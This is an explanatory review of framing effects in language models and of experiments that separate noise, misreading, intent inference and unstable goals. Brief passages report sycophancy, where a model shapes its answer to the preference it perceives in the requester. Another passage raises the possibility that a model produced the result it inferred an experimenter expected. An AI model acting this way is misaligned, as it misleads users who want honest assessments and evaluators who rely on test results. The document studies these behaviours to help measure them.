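# Experiments that separate inference about a requester's intent from noise in language model framing effects

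## Framing effects in language models and what could explain them

A framing effect occurs when a change in wording changes a judgment or choice while the facts stay the same. Psychologists have studied such effects in people for more than forty years. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show them too.

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, asked six models to choose between a safe and a risky programme for a disease outbreak that threatens 600 people. In one version, the safe programme saves 200 people for certain, while the risky one has a 1-in-3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2-in-3 chance of saving no one. In the other version, 400 people die for certain under the safe programme, while the risky one has a 1-in-3 chance that nobody dies and a 2-in-3 chance that all 600 die. Both versions offer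 the same two programmes, because if 200 of the 600 people are saved, the other 400 die.

The wording still changed the models' answers. Across this problem and three built like it (about a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 took the safe option in every run under the gain wording and in 38% of runs under the loss wording. All six models chose the safe option more often under the gain wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points. When the models could first read a few short cards about each option's attributes, such as cost and reliability, most of the gaps shrank, but the gap on the outbreak problem persisted. GPT-4.1 then chose the safe programme in all 90 runs of the "saved" version and in 66 of 90 runs of the "die" version.

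A framing effect gives a developer little to worry about if it comes from the model making a sensible guess about what the requester wanted. But if the model pursues different goals whenever someone rewords its task, the developer has a serious problem, because tests under one wording would not predict behaviour under another.

### Frames, shifts and description invariance

A frame is one of two or more logically equivalent wordings of the same facts, options or request. The framing shift is the difference in a respondent's answers between two frames, measured in percentage points for choices or scale points for ratings. GPT-4.1's shift was 62 points. The requester is the person or system that the model treats as the prompt's author.

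Description invariance is the principle that equivalent descriptions of the options should lead to the same choice. Many decision researchers treat it as a basic requirement of rationality, so they count every framing shift as an error. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that the principle applies only to someone who has a complete ranking of the options and can learn nothing useful from the speaker's choice of words. Each condition often fails for people, and neither is guaranteed to hold for a language model.

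Researchers mostly study framing with two kinds of task. In attribute framing, the respondent judges one thing on one dimension. For example, people rate a treatment more highly when told that 85% of patients survive at least five years after it than when told that 15% die within five years. In risky-choice framing, the respondent picks between a certain outcome and a gamble, and both options are described as gains or both as losses. One example is the outbreak problem, whose original version the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. People who answer it lean toward the certain option under gain wording and toward the gamble under loss wording.

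Findings from one task may not carry over to the other. A doctor who cites a treatment's mortality rate may be hinting at a low opinion of it, but a speaker who describes both programmes in terms of deaths gives no obvious hint about which one to pick.

### A comparison across 82 models

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, tested a much wider range of models on a different task. They gave two wordings of a voting game to 82 models from 11 families (lines of models such as Claude, GPT or Llama). Each model answered each wording 20 times, for a total of 3,280 classified responses. In the game, everyone picks option A or option B. Anyone who picks A always survives, but those who pick B die unless enough other people also pick B.

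One wording describes the danger to the individual: choose A and you will survive, choose B and you will die if less than 50% choose B. The other describes the group: if more than 50% choose A, those who chose B die, and if more than 50% choose B, everyone survives. Models picked B, the risky vote, in 70 of 1,640 responses (4.3%) under the individual wording and in 1,128 of 1,640 (68.8%) under the group wording. The shift varied widely by model family. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's went from 25% to 35%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

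Wang and Zhang call their study observational and warn that it does not establish a causal link between how developers align their models and how sensitive those models are to framing. They are right, but they controlled which text each model saw, so the text did change the answers. It is much less clear which feature of the text changed them, because each frame had only one wording and the two wordings differ in more than emphasis. Only the individual wording opens by stating that every living human must choose. It also omits what happens to a B-voter when B wins, while the group wording omits that A-voters survive when A wins. A careful reader can infer both outcomes, but a model might not.

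Reasoning before answering seems to reduce framing effects. In an exploratory analysis of the same data, the shift was about 76 points for responses without visible reasoning and 25 points for responses with it, though the two subsets may also contain different models. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) reports a similar divide among 20 models choosing between gambles. The choices of conversational models shifted with gain or loss wording and with the order of the options, while those of models trained for mathematical reasoning barely shifted.

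Reasoning may not eliminate framing effects. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for advice on 240 consequential decisions in areas such as medicine and finance, giving the odds either as a chance of success or as the matching chance of not succeeding. The recommendation (yes, no or uncertain) changed in 32.4% of matched cases. It changed in 32.6% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Ge and colleagues place in the insensitive group. A likely reason for the difference is that a model can calculate the average payoff of a gamble with stated payoffs, whereas the decision to accept a treatment with a 40% chance of success depends on what the patient cares about, which the model can't calculate.

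### Why an identical prompt can get different replies

All these figures are rates over many runs, because a language model need not give the same reply twice. A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token it knows, the software turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks the next token. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If the reply is a single letter and the score of A exceeds the score of B by $d$, then at temperature $T$ the chance of A, leaving other tokens aside, is

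$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

A large framing shift doesn't prove a strong preference, because its size also depends on the sampling temperature. If one wording puts A's score half a point ahead and the other puts B's half a point ahead, a model at temperature 1 answers A about 62% of the time under the first wording and 38% under the second, a shift of 24 points. At temperature 0.1, the same scores give 99% and 1%. Chandramouli and Gernand sampled at temperature 1, but Wang and Zhang sampled at 0.1, where a small change in a nearly even choice can look like a complete reversal. At that setting, a model's 20 repeats will also often be nearly identical, so 3,280 responses provide less evidence than the same number of independent responses would.

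Reasoning before answering adds another source of variation, because an early difference in sampling can lead to a different line of argument. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason several times about the same case and estimate a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

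### Five candidate explanations

Some apparent framing effects are noise. Resampling noise is variation between one model's repeated answers to an identical prompt. If a model picks the safe option 60% of the time under either frame, running each frame once will give two different answers 48% of the time, which can be mistaken for a framing effect. Wording noise comes from incidental details of phrasing and has no consistent direction across paraphrases. When Chandramouli and Gernand compared their original scenarios with two paraphrases that kept the frame, the framing shift differed between versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

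A model may also misread one of the texts. The loss wordings in the advice experiment include phrases such as "20% chance of not succeeding", and Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, note that language models frequently misinterpret negation. A model that misses the "not" takes an 80% chance of success for a 20% chance, and caution is a reasonable response to those lower odds. Misreading is easiest to see where a question has a correct answer. *FramingQA* (2026) reports that models that answer a question in law, medicine or finance correctly can fail on it under another framing, or even under another phrasing of the same framing.

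Framing effects could also come from intent inference, in which a model infers the requester's beliefs, attitude or wishes from their wording. A user who asks about an operation "that kills 15% of patients" sounds reluctant, and a model might reasonably take that into account. Psychologists use the term "information leakage" when a speaker's choice between equivalent frames conveys something relevant. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) raises the possibility that models trained to be helpful fit their answers to the preferences they perceive in the user. In the voting game, a model could easily read "everyone will survive" as a request to cooperate.

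Alternatively, the model may have no settled preference, so the wording can affect its choice. In the outbreak problem, both programmes save 200 people on average, so a respondent who cares only about the expected number of lives saved has no reason to favour either, and anything can tip the choice. A respondent with incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked, is in a similar position. The advice experiment gives this explanation some support. Of the 2,153 changed recommendations that Zhang and colleagues counted, 2,111 went into or out of "uncertain", and only 42 switched between yes and no. A model close to the threshold between having an opinion and having none would produce roughly this pattern, but so would a model with a firm opinion and a shifting standard for voicing it.

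The last candidate, and the worrying one, is an unstable goal, where a model strictly prefers one outcome to another but reverses that preference when the wording changes in ways that carry no relevant information. For example, under the "saved" wording, a model might still choose the safe programme after the risky programme's odds improve somewhat. Under the "die" wording, the same model might still choose the gamble even when the safe programme would save 250 people instead of 200. It would then save fewer people on average in each version because of a preference that it reverses in the other.

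### What it means to attribute a goal to a model

Here, saying that a model has a goal means that some ranking of outcomes predicts what it will choose, including in situations the observer has not yet seen. This is a purely behavioural sense of "goal", and it implies nothing about consciousness or inner experience. People already talk this way when they say a thermostat "tries" to keep a room warm, an example from *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026). Some philosophers hold that a real goal also needs an internal state that represents it, and Sen Sharma and colleagues look for such states inside a coding model. A framing experiment records only answers, so it can test only for goals in the behavioural sense.

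Smolin and Wilder give an example of such a test for beliefs. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases, such as whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease. They used some of the answers to infer the model's degree of belief that the patient is ill, expressed as a single number, and then used that number to predict the other answers. This worked well for the most capable models.

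Smolin and Wilder also worded the same decision as a probability above which to act, as how much worse one kind of error is than another, and as a bet. Weaker models often acted only at higher confidence when the decision was worded as a bet, while GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model tested, behaved almost the same under all three wordings. Even in the weaker models, a single underlying belief explained part of the behaviour across all three. A model's behaviour can therefore shift with the framing while its belief stays the same, and Smolin and Wilder note that ordinary risk aversion might explain the caution about bets.

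By the same standard, calling a model's goal unstable requires that one ranking predict its choices across many problems under one frame and that a contrary ranking predict them under the other. A shift on one question is not enough to show this.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the narrower point that inferences about an agent's goal are only as reliable as the agent's picture of its environment. This matters for framing effects because a model that has misread a question can behave exactly like a model with a different goal.

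### Why two frames are not enough

All five explanations allow the two frames to produce different percentages. GPT-4.1's figures of 100% and 38% come from 120 runs per frame, which is enough to rule out resampling noise as the only explanation. The other explanations remain possible. Chandramouli and Gernand point out that their two outbreak texts may not read as exact complements, because one gives only the number saved and the other states that 400 people will die. The mention of deaths might equally suggest that the requester cannot accept any certain loss of life, or it might tip a choice that was evenly balanced.

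In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave the classic disease problem to gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. When the prompt presented it as a routine task, the model chose the sure option almost every time under both frames, and the shift was 2 points. When the prompt named the psychological effect under study, the model chose the sure option in 99.4% of runs under the gain frame and 37.5% under the loss frame. These figures are almost the same as GPT-4.1's, but here the shift depended on a label that has nothing to do with the value of lives. The model may have produced the result it inferred the experimenter expected, or treated the label as an instruction; Bose's design does not distinguish between these explanations. The two percentages alone are therefore not enough to tell this case from GPT-4.1's, or to tell whether an unstable goal caused either shift.

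An experiment to separate these explanations has to vary something besides the frame. Repeated runs and several paraphrases of each frame show how much the answers vary when the frame stays the same. Questions about the facts, such as how many people die if the safe programme goes ahead, show whether the model understood both texts. To isolate intent inference, the experimenter has to keep the wording fixed and change what it reveals about the requester, for example by telling the model that a coin toss picked the wording. Slightly improving one option helps distinguish a model with a firm ranking from one that had no preference to start with.

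A single shift can have more than one cause. If GPT-4.1's 62-point shift fell to 30 points after the notice about the coin toss, intent inference would plausibly explain the 32-point drop, provided that the notice did not change the answers in some other way. The remaining 30 points would still need an explanation.

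## What a speaker's choice of wording reveals to a listener

Telling respondents that a coin toss picked the wording can shrink a framing shift only if they would otherwise have taken information from the wording. Since 2003, psychologists have used cups of water, dice and reports on research teams to test whether wording conveys information between human speakers and listeners. The evidence is good for attribute framing but limited for risky choices like the outbreak problem.

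### Logical equivalence and information equivalence

Two statements are logically equivalent if neither can be true without the other, as with "85% of patients survive" and "15% of patients die." In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) argued that a framing shift is irrational only if the frames also meet a stricter condition, information equivalence, which means that a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from the speaker's choice of frame.

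1. Speakers do not choose between equivalent frames at random.
2. Their choice depends partly on facts they know or attitudes they hold, such as whether a treatment does better than the usual one.
3. Listeners know this, at least tacitly.
4. Those facts or attitudes bear on the listener's decision.

If all four conditions hold, the listener learns different things from the two frames and can respond differently to them without being inconsistent. If any condition fails, this defence of the different responses fails too. For example, a cook who reads "half a dozen eggs" instead of "six eggs" may learn something about the recipe's author, but nothing that changes how many eggs to use.

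A speaker's saying "85% survive" is not equivalent to the speaker's saying "15% die", even though each statement can be deduced from the other. Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that the two statements therefore need not lead to the same decision, because an experimenter cannot give participants a bare fact, only a statement of it in particular words. The same is true of a language model, which gets the facts of a problem only through somebody's words.

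### Evidence from speakers and listeners

The best-known evidence for the first two premises is an experiment that Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson published in 2003. They asked people to describe a 4-ounce cup with water at the 2-ounce line. According to a blog post, *Is the glass half full or half empty?* (2018), 88% called the cup half full when it had started empty, but only 31% did when it had started full. Speakers tend to name whichever quantity has increased relative to a reference point, here the earlier water level.

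McKenzie and Nelson also tested listeners. As McKenzie and colleagues recount, people who read that someone had called a glass "half empty" were more likely to conclude that it used to be full. In a medical version, people read that a new treatment had either a 50% survival rate or a 50% mortality rate. Those who read the survival rate were more likely to infer that the old treatment had saved fewer patients.

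Direct questions like these might prompt inferences that people would not otherwise make. Sher and McKenzie therefore gave participants one full and one empty cup and asked them, "just to get things started", to pour water from one into the other and place "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. After pouring, both cups held the same amount. Participants chose the originally full cup more often when asked for a half-empty one, and a follow-up questionnaire showed that they had not guessed the purpose. *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* (Pander Maat, Staal and Holleman, 2021) describes a Dutch replication in which 84% of those asked for a half-empty cup chose the one they had poured from, and 60% of those asked for a half-full cup chose the one they had poured into.

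The reference point can also be an expectation. Sher and McKenzie had people roll a die six times and report the result. Some dice had one black side and five white sides, and others had five black sides and one white side. Some were secretly weighted so that unexpected results came up often enough to study. When three of the six rolls came up black, 83% of participants reported the number of black rolls if their die had one black side, compared with 36% if it had five.

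The research-team study extends this from facts to attitudes. In an earlier experiment, people playing supervisors gave a bigger budget to a team with 30 successful projects out of 50 than to one with 20 unsuccessful projects out of 50, although the two records are the same. Sher and McKenzie had participants read about either a brilliant team or a hopeless one, with identical success rates, and then report the team's record to a supervisor. Participants were much more likely to mention successes when the team was brilliant. A supervisor who hears about successes therefore has some reason to believe the speaker thinks well of the team, and a somewhat larger budget is a sensible response.

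Speakers can reveal information through their wording without intending to. *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?* (Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues, 2018) repeated the cup experiment in Japanese. In the first experiment, 40% of participants chose "half full" for a glass that had been empty, compared with 21% for one that had been full. In the second, the only hint was a photograph of a nearly empty or nearly full glass, shown in a separate estimation task just beforehand. After seeing the nearly empty glass, 52% chose "half full", compared with 33% after seeing the nearly full one. None of the participants whose choices fitted this pattern mentioned the photograph when explaining their choice.

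Showing that listeners can draw an inference from a frame doesn't prove that the inference causes the framing shift. The traditional explanation of attribute framing is that "lean" has nicer associations than "fat". In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether inference plays a part, using sentences such as "girls do just as well as boys at math", which treat boys as the standard. Participants read a short report containing such sentences, or the same sentences with the groups swapped, and then said which group was naturally better at maths. Those who had scored higher on a separate test of reading implied meaning were more likely to pick the group that the sentences treated as the standard. This is a correlation, but it held after Holmes and colleagues controlled for several other social and reasoning skills. More direct evidence of cause comes from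 a 2017 yoked experiment, which gave one group's inferences to a second group that never saw the frame.

A listener can also notice a hint and reject it. In the first experiment by Holmes and colleagues, the shift was 42 percentage points among people who did not name the comparison sentences as an influence on their answer, and 22 points among those who did. When the sentences compared groups that carry no stereotype about maths, recognising the influence made no such difference, presumably because people had nothing to object to. McKenzie, Liersch and Sher, in *Framing Effects, Default Effects, and Trust*, similarly report smaller framing effects when people distrust the source, which pleasant associations alone would not obviously predict.

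### The inference in numbers

Bayes' rule gives the size of the inference that a frame justifies. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be two possible states of the world and $F$ the frame that the listener hears. Then

$$\frac{P(S_1 \mid F)}{P(S_2 \mid F)} = \frac{P(S_1)}{P(S_2)} \times \frac{P(F \mid S_1)}{P(F \mid S_2)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds, or how much more likely $S_1$ is than $S_2$ after the listener hears the frame. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, before the listener hears it. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often speakers use the frame in each state.

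In an invented example, a patient thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a new treatment beats the usual one. If it does, doctors say "85% survive" with probability 0.8 and "15% die" with probability 0.2. If it doesn't, they say each with probability 0.5. The prior odds are 1, so hearing "85% survive" raises the odds to 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, a probability of 0.62, and hearing "15% die" lowers them to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, a probability of 0.29. If the patient's goal in both cases is to take the new treatment only if it is probably better, they should accept it after hearing "85% survive" and decline it after hearing "15% die".

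In this example, the less common frame shifts the patient's belief more, lowering it by 21 points, while the more common frame raises it by 12. The cup experiment has the same asymmetry. If the cup was equally likely to have started full or empty, the percentages above imply that a listener who hears "half full" should be 74% confident that it was previously empty, while one who hears "half empty" should be 85% confident that it was previously full. McKenzie and colleagues note that real listeners also draw the stronger conclusion from "half empty".

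Now suppose a coin toss picks the doctor's sentence. Each frame then has probability 0.5 whether or not the treatment is better, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the patient's probability that the treatment is better should stay at 0.5 after either sentence. The patient also learns nothing about the treatment from the wording if the hospital's forms always give survival rates, because the choice of frame doesn't depend on how good the treatment is.

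Most framing experiments assign frames at random, so the frame a participant sees is uninformative. But participants usually have no way of knowing that. A participant who assumes that someone chose the words for ordinary reasons will reason sensibly but reach a false conclusion. If the experimenter discloses the random choice and the participant believes it, the part of the framing effect that comes from this inference should disappear.

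How likely a speaker is to choose a given wording depends on the conversation. Pander Maat and colleagues gave people figures for two years, such as the shares of cats and dogs in an animal shelter. When asked to describe the latest situation, people mostly named the larger share, but when asked to describe the development, they mostly named the share that had grown. Since 85% is a large majority, many doctors might say "survive" whatever they thought of the treatment. If the probabilities in the invented example were 0.95 and 0.8 instead, the patient's belief would be 0.54 after "85% survive" and 0.20 after "15% die", so nearly all the change would come from the unusual wording. An experimenter could test for this by adding a third version that gives both percentages and checking which frame shifts answers relative to that version.

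### From a doctor's wording to a prompt

A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so it could well have picked up these regularities. Suppose one manager asks a chatbot whether to renew funding for a team that "succeeded in 30 of its 50 projects", and another asks about a team that "failed in 20 of its 50 projects". Going by the research-team study, the first manager probably thinks more highly of the team and hopes for a yes.

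The model could use this in two ways. It could treat the manager's opinion as evidence about the team, since the manager has presumably seen the team at work. Sher and McKenzie defend this inference. Or it could treat the manager's hope as a guide to which answer the manager will like. The hope is relevant if the manager wants help writing a case for renewal, but it is not evidence of whether the team is any good. So if the manager wants an honest assessment, the fourth premise fails and the shift is a fault, which developers call sycophancy.

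Even a sycophantic shift differs from an unstable goal, though. A model that always tries to please the requester has the same aim under both wordings, but its answers differ because it infers different things about what would please. A developer would want to fix that, but the fix would differ from the one needed if the model's ranking of outcomes had changed. The human experiments cannot show which of these explains a given model's shift, or whether the model draws such inferences at all. They show only that ordinary language supports these inferences and that people make them.

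### Why the outbreak problem is harder to explain

In attribute framing, speakers use positive words for things they rate highly, and listeners then rate those things more highly. The outbreak problem has no such simple match between what the wording reveals and how listeners respond, because each version describes both programmes in the same terms. According to McKenzie and colleagues, a leakage explanation would need to show that whatever leads speakers to pick the gain frame for both options also justifies choosing the certain one. To their knowledge, nobody has established this.

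Some results suggest that a speaker's wording reveals which option they prefer. Sher and McKenzie showed people full descriptions of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to a committee. The certain programme was described in terms of lives saved by 81% of those who preferred it and 48% of those who preferred the gamble. For a listener who initially considered either preference equally likely, hearing "saved" would raise the probability that the speaker favours the certain programme to 63%, and hearing "die" would lower it to 27%. In another experiment, people assigned to argue for the certain programme were more likely to choose the "saved" wording for both programmes than people assigned to argue for the gamble.

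Neither result settles whether risky-choice frames leak important information, a question Sher and McKenzie answered with "we do not know". When participants could word each programme separately, they mostly described the gamble as a chance that 600 people would be saved and a chance that 600 would die, whichever programme they preferred. The standard problem doesn't mix the two frames in this way. The persuasion task did use one frame for both programmes, but it may have led people to work out how a listener would react, which they might not do in normal conversation.

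The leading explanation, prospect theory, doesn't involve the speaker. It holds that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life saved or lost counts for less than the one before (Kühberger, 2023, *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*). If the value of saving $x$ people were $\sqrt{x}$, to take an arbitrary curve of the right shape, then saving 200 for certain would be worth 14.1 and a one-third chance of saving 600 only 8.2. If losing $x$ people were worth $-\sqrt{x}$, a certain loss of 400 would be worth −20 and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 would be worth −16.3. With these values, people would prefer the certain programme when the outcomes are described as lives saved, but the gamble when they are described as lives lost. The reference point here is the respondent's own, which, as *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian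 Paternalism* points out, has nothing to do with the one a speaker communicates through a choice of frame.

It is therefore risky to assume that language models infer intent from the wording of the outbreak problem, but the problem is a reasonable way to test whether they do. A model that valued outcomes as prospect theory describes would change its ranking of the programmes with the wording, whatever it inferred about the requester, which would be much closer to having an unstable goal than to inferring intent.

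### Whether the two versions mean the same thing

Some psychologists offer a different defense of people's answers to the disease problem, arguing that the two versions differ even in what they literally describe. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, while the gamble accounts for all 600. In 1995 Anton Kühberger expanded the certain option to "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved", and the framing effect vanished.

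David Mandel argued in 2014 that people read the number as a minimum. If at least 200 people will be saved, the certain programme may save more than the gamble does on average, but if at least 400 will die, it may save fewer. On this reading, someone who wants to save as many people as possible should choose the certain programme in the first version and the gamble in the second. McKenzie and colleagues report a more general objection from Bart Geurts, that the two sentences are not synonyms because a speaker can sensibly welcome the news that 200 will be saved but not the news that 400 will die.

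*On glasses half full or half empty* sensibly argues that nobody can judge whether a choice is rational before settling how the chooser should interpret the options. But the specific claims have not held up well. Mandel changed the wording to "exactly 200". *Exactly* (Simmons and Nelson, 2013) reports that with the original wording, his participants chose the certain programme 58% of the time under the gain frame and 26% under the loss frame. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap halved, from 32 points to 16, but with about 38 people in each group, the reduction could easily have been due to chance.

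Simmons and Nelson repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect despite the word "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" in a classroom version for years; among 250 students, 63% chose the certain programme under the gain frame and 25% under the loss frame. Complete descriptions don't reliably remove the effect either, as DeKay (2026) found in a replication and extension of earlier work, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*. McKenzie and colleagues, who aren't trying to show that people are irrational, also doubt the "at least" reading, because similar effects occur with money gambles, where it makes little sense to treat a stated sum as a minimum.

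So ambiguity probably explains only part of the human effect, and perhaps very little of it. The human results don't show how a particular language model reads the sentences, but an experimenter can easily check by writing "exactly" and stating the fate of all 600 people in both versions. Telling the model that a coin toss picked the sentence would not replace this check, because the model could still treat "200 people will be saved" as a minimum. If the framing effect persisted for that reason, an experimenter who had skipped the check might mistake a difference in reading for a change of goal.

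## Measuring noise and balancing the frames

An experimenter has to establish that the frame caused a shift in the answers before investigating why it did. Two sets of answers can differ by chance, because of an oddly phrased sentence, or because the prompts also differed in topic or layout. Repeated runs and paraphrases measure the noise, and counterbalancing removes the differences in topic and layout.

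### Repeating the same prompt

To estimate resampling noise, the experimenter sends a model the identical prompt many times, starting a new conversation each time. If the model picks the safe option with probability $p$, the share of safe choices in $n$ runs typically misses $p$ by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which statisticians call the standard error. In 95% of experiments, the miss is less than about twice this amount. For an evenly divided model, that means 18 points with 30 runs and 9 points with 120.

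At temperature 0, a model always takes the highest-scoring token, so in principle every repeat should be identical. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated runs at this setting still disagreed about whether an answer was correct in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, because the systems that run the models are not fully deterministic. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) is nearly right to treat this setting as removing sampling noise entirely.

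Refusals need separate treatment. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) estimates resampling noise as the standard deviation of ten answers to one prompt. When a model gives fewer than two valid answers, the paper treats the noise as undefined instead of zero, because otherwise a model that refused every time would look perfectly stable.

### Rewording within a frame

To measure wording noise, the experimenter needs many paraphrases of each frame, because repeating one prompt never changes the wording. For example, "200 people will definitely be saved" and "the programme is certain to save 200 people" are both gain wordings, so a difference between the answers to them is not a framing effect.

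Faghih and colleagues measured both kinds of noise together. They asked four models each question in seven equivalent wordings, five times per wording. They then compared pairs of answers to the same question. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, one answer was right and the other wrong more often when the wordings differed than when they were the same. For Qwen-3 8B on questions designed to attract common misconceptions, this happened in 17.2% of pairs with different wordings and 6.6% of pairs with the same wording. In the one exception, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, so its answers had little room to differ in correctness.

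*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports a much smaller effect of wording on open-ended requests. Across 42 models, the average similarity between replies was 0.821 for the same prompt and 0.781 for paraphrases of it. But these scores compare whole texts, and two pieces of advice with nearly the same text can end in opposite recommendations.

The two kinds of noise call for different remedies. Suppose an experimenter uses $k$ paraphrases of a frame and runs each one $n$ times. If $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation between paraphrases and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation between single answers to one paraphrase, the variance of the frame's average is

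$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{kn}$$

Running the same text more times shrinks only the second term. In a hypothetical case, an evenly divided model has $\sigma_r = 50$ points, and paraphrases differ by $\sigma_w = 15$ points. With 120 runs of one wording, the standard error for that frame is about 16 points. Splitting the same 120 runs evenly across 12 wordings reduces it to about 6 points.

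### Disagreement within and across frames

A framing effect should make answers to different frames disagree more often than answers to the same frame. How much more often follows from a little algebra. Let a model choose the safe option with probability $p$ under one frame and $q$ under the other. Two independent answers, one from each frame, disagree with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Two answers from the same frame disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$ or $2q(1-q)$. Subtracting the average of these two from the cross-frame rate leaves

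$$(p-q)^2$$

The extra disagreement is therefore the square of the framing shift. A shift of 25 points adds only about 6 points of disagreement, which is easy to miss in a small experiment.

Zhang and colleagues made this comparison in a follow-up to their advice experiment. In the main run, they gave each prompt to each of seven models only once, so they couldn't measure resampling noise. The models rated the proposed action's risk 0.285 points higher under loss wording, on a scale from 1 to 5. For the follow-up, they rewrote 32 scenarios as conversational requests and had three models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answer each version three times at temperature 0. Two answers to the same frame gave different recommendations in 7.1% of comparisons, while two answers to opposite frames did so in 34.3%. The average risk rating was 0.363 points higher under loss wording.

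Resampling noise clearly can't account for this. If each case is treated as a choice between two recommendations, the 27-point excess could mean that the frame completely reversed the answer in 27% of cases and changed nothing in the rest, or that it caused a shift of about 52 points in every case.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the probability sentence in both versions with one that gave the chances of both success and failure. This made the two prompts identical, so the comparison became another measure of resampling noise. The recommendations differed in 6.7% of cases, close to the earlier 7.1%, and the difference in risk ratings vanished.

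Wording noise is less well covered because each scenario had only one conversational rewrite. The 7.1% therefore includes no variation between paraphrases. The original templates also produced an average risk shift of 0.363, which is somewhat reassuring, but two sets of prompts can have the same average while many individual recommendations differ. Gemini 2.5 Pro's recommendation changed with the frame in 14.1% of cases in the follow-up, compared with 32.6% in the main run. The two runs used different wordings and numbers of scenarios, so the cause of this gap is unclear.

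The direction of a shift can also help explain it. When the chance of success was 20%, the loss wording gave an 80% chance of not succeeding. A model that missed the "not" would have rated the action less risky under that wording. Instead, the main run's risk ratings rose most in this condition, by 0.535 points, and least when the chance of success was 80%, by 0.109. Missed negation is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

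Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, included the paraphrase baseline that the advice experiment lacked. They reworded dilemmas for three small open models. When the new text emphasised values favouring the option that the model had rejected, 36% to 47% of decisions changed, depending on the model, compared with 18% to 22% for paraphrases that kept the original frame. When the new text described one option more vividly, 9% to 17% of decisions changed, compared with 11% to 19% for paraphrases of the same options. Without the baseline, the vivid wording would have looked like a modest framing effect.

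The value wordings beat the baseline, but they may not be equivalent to the originals. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate", which a model could reasonably treat as a different post.

A baseline can also be too lenient. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) studies how models respond to two conflicting instructions of equal authority, framed in three ways. It measures the distance between two sets of responses on a scale from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). The average distance between framings was 0.24 to 0.34, depending on the model, compared with 0.02 to 0.08 between paraphrases. But the paraphrases changed only the phrase connecting the two instructions, and a fuller rewording would probably have moved the responses further.

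### A framing effect in one wording out of 1,024

*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024; current version dated 24 November 2026) illustrates the risk of testing only one wording. The model chooses between Flight A, which costs $200 and takes 5 hours, and Flight B, which costs $350 and takes 2 hours. When Mohammadi inserted "only" before "$200" to make the price seem small, the probability that Meta's model Muse Glimmer chose Flight A rose from 0.438 to 0.531. Mohammadi read these probabilities directly from the model, so they contain no resampling noise.

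Mohammadi then wrote ten small edits that left the flights unchanged, such as replacing "costs" with "is priced at" or adding a blank line after the question. Using or omitting each edit gives $2^{10}$ = 1,024 versions of the question. Mohammadi compared each version with and without "only". Adding "only" raised the probability of the cheaper flight in 347 versions, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248.

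The average effect was −0.01 in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's), compared with +0.38 at the original wording. Inserting four invisible characters after the question moved the probability from 0.438 to 0.531, exactly as much as "only" had.

Mohammadi also reports a Shapley value, a measure from game theory that divides a result among its contributors. It averages a contributor's effect over every order in which the contributors could join. For the word "only", with $m = 10$ other edits, it is

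$$\phi = \sum_S \frac{d(S)}{(m+1)\binom{m}{|S|}}$$

where $d(S)$ is the effect of adding "only" when the set $S$ of edits is already in place, and $|S|$ is the number of edits in that set. The result was 0.03, also close to zero. This formula gives the same total weight to each possible number of edits, so the original wording counts for 1/11 of the total instead of 1/1,024. That version alone contributes 0.03. For measuring wording noise, the plain average is therefore easier to interpret.

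An average near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions, so the counts matter. They also show that the result for Muse Glimmer doesn't apply to every model or task. In the same flight question, "only" made Google's Gemma 4 31B less likely to choose the cheaper flight in 1,021 of the 1,024 versions. When the flights were swapped, making the cheaper one Flight B, "only" still had this effect in 1,005 versions. When both flights took 5 hours, "only" also made Muse Glimmer less likely to choose the cheaper flight in 946 versions.

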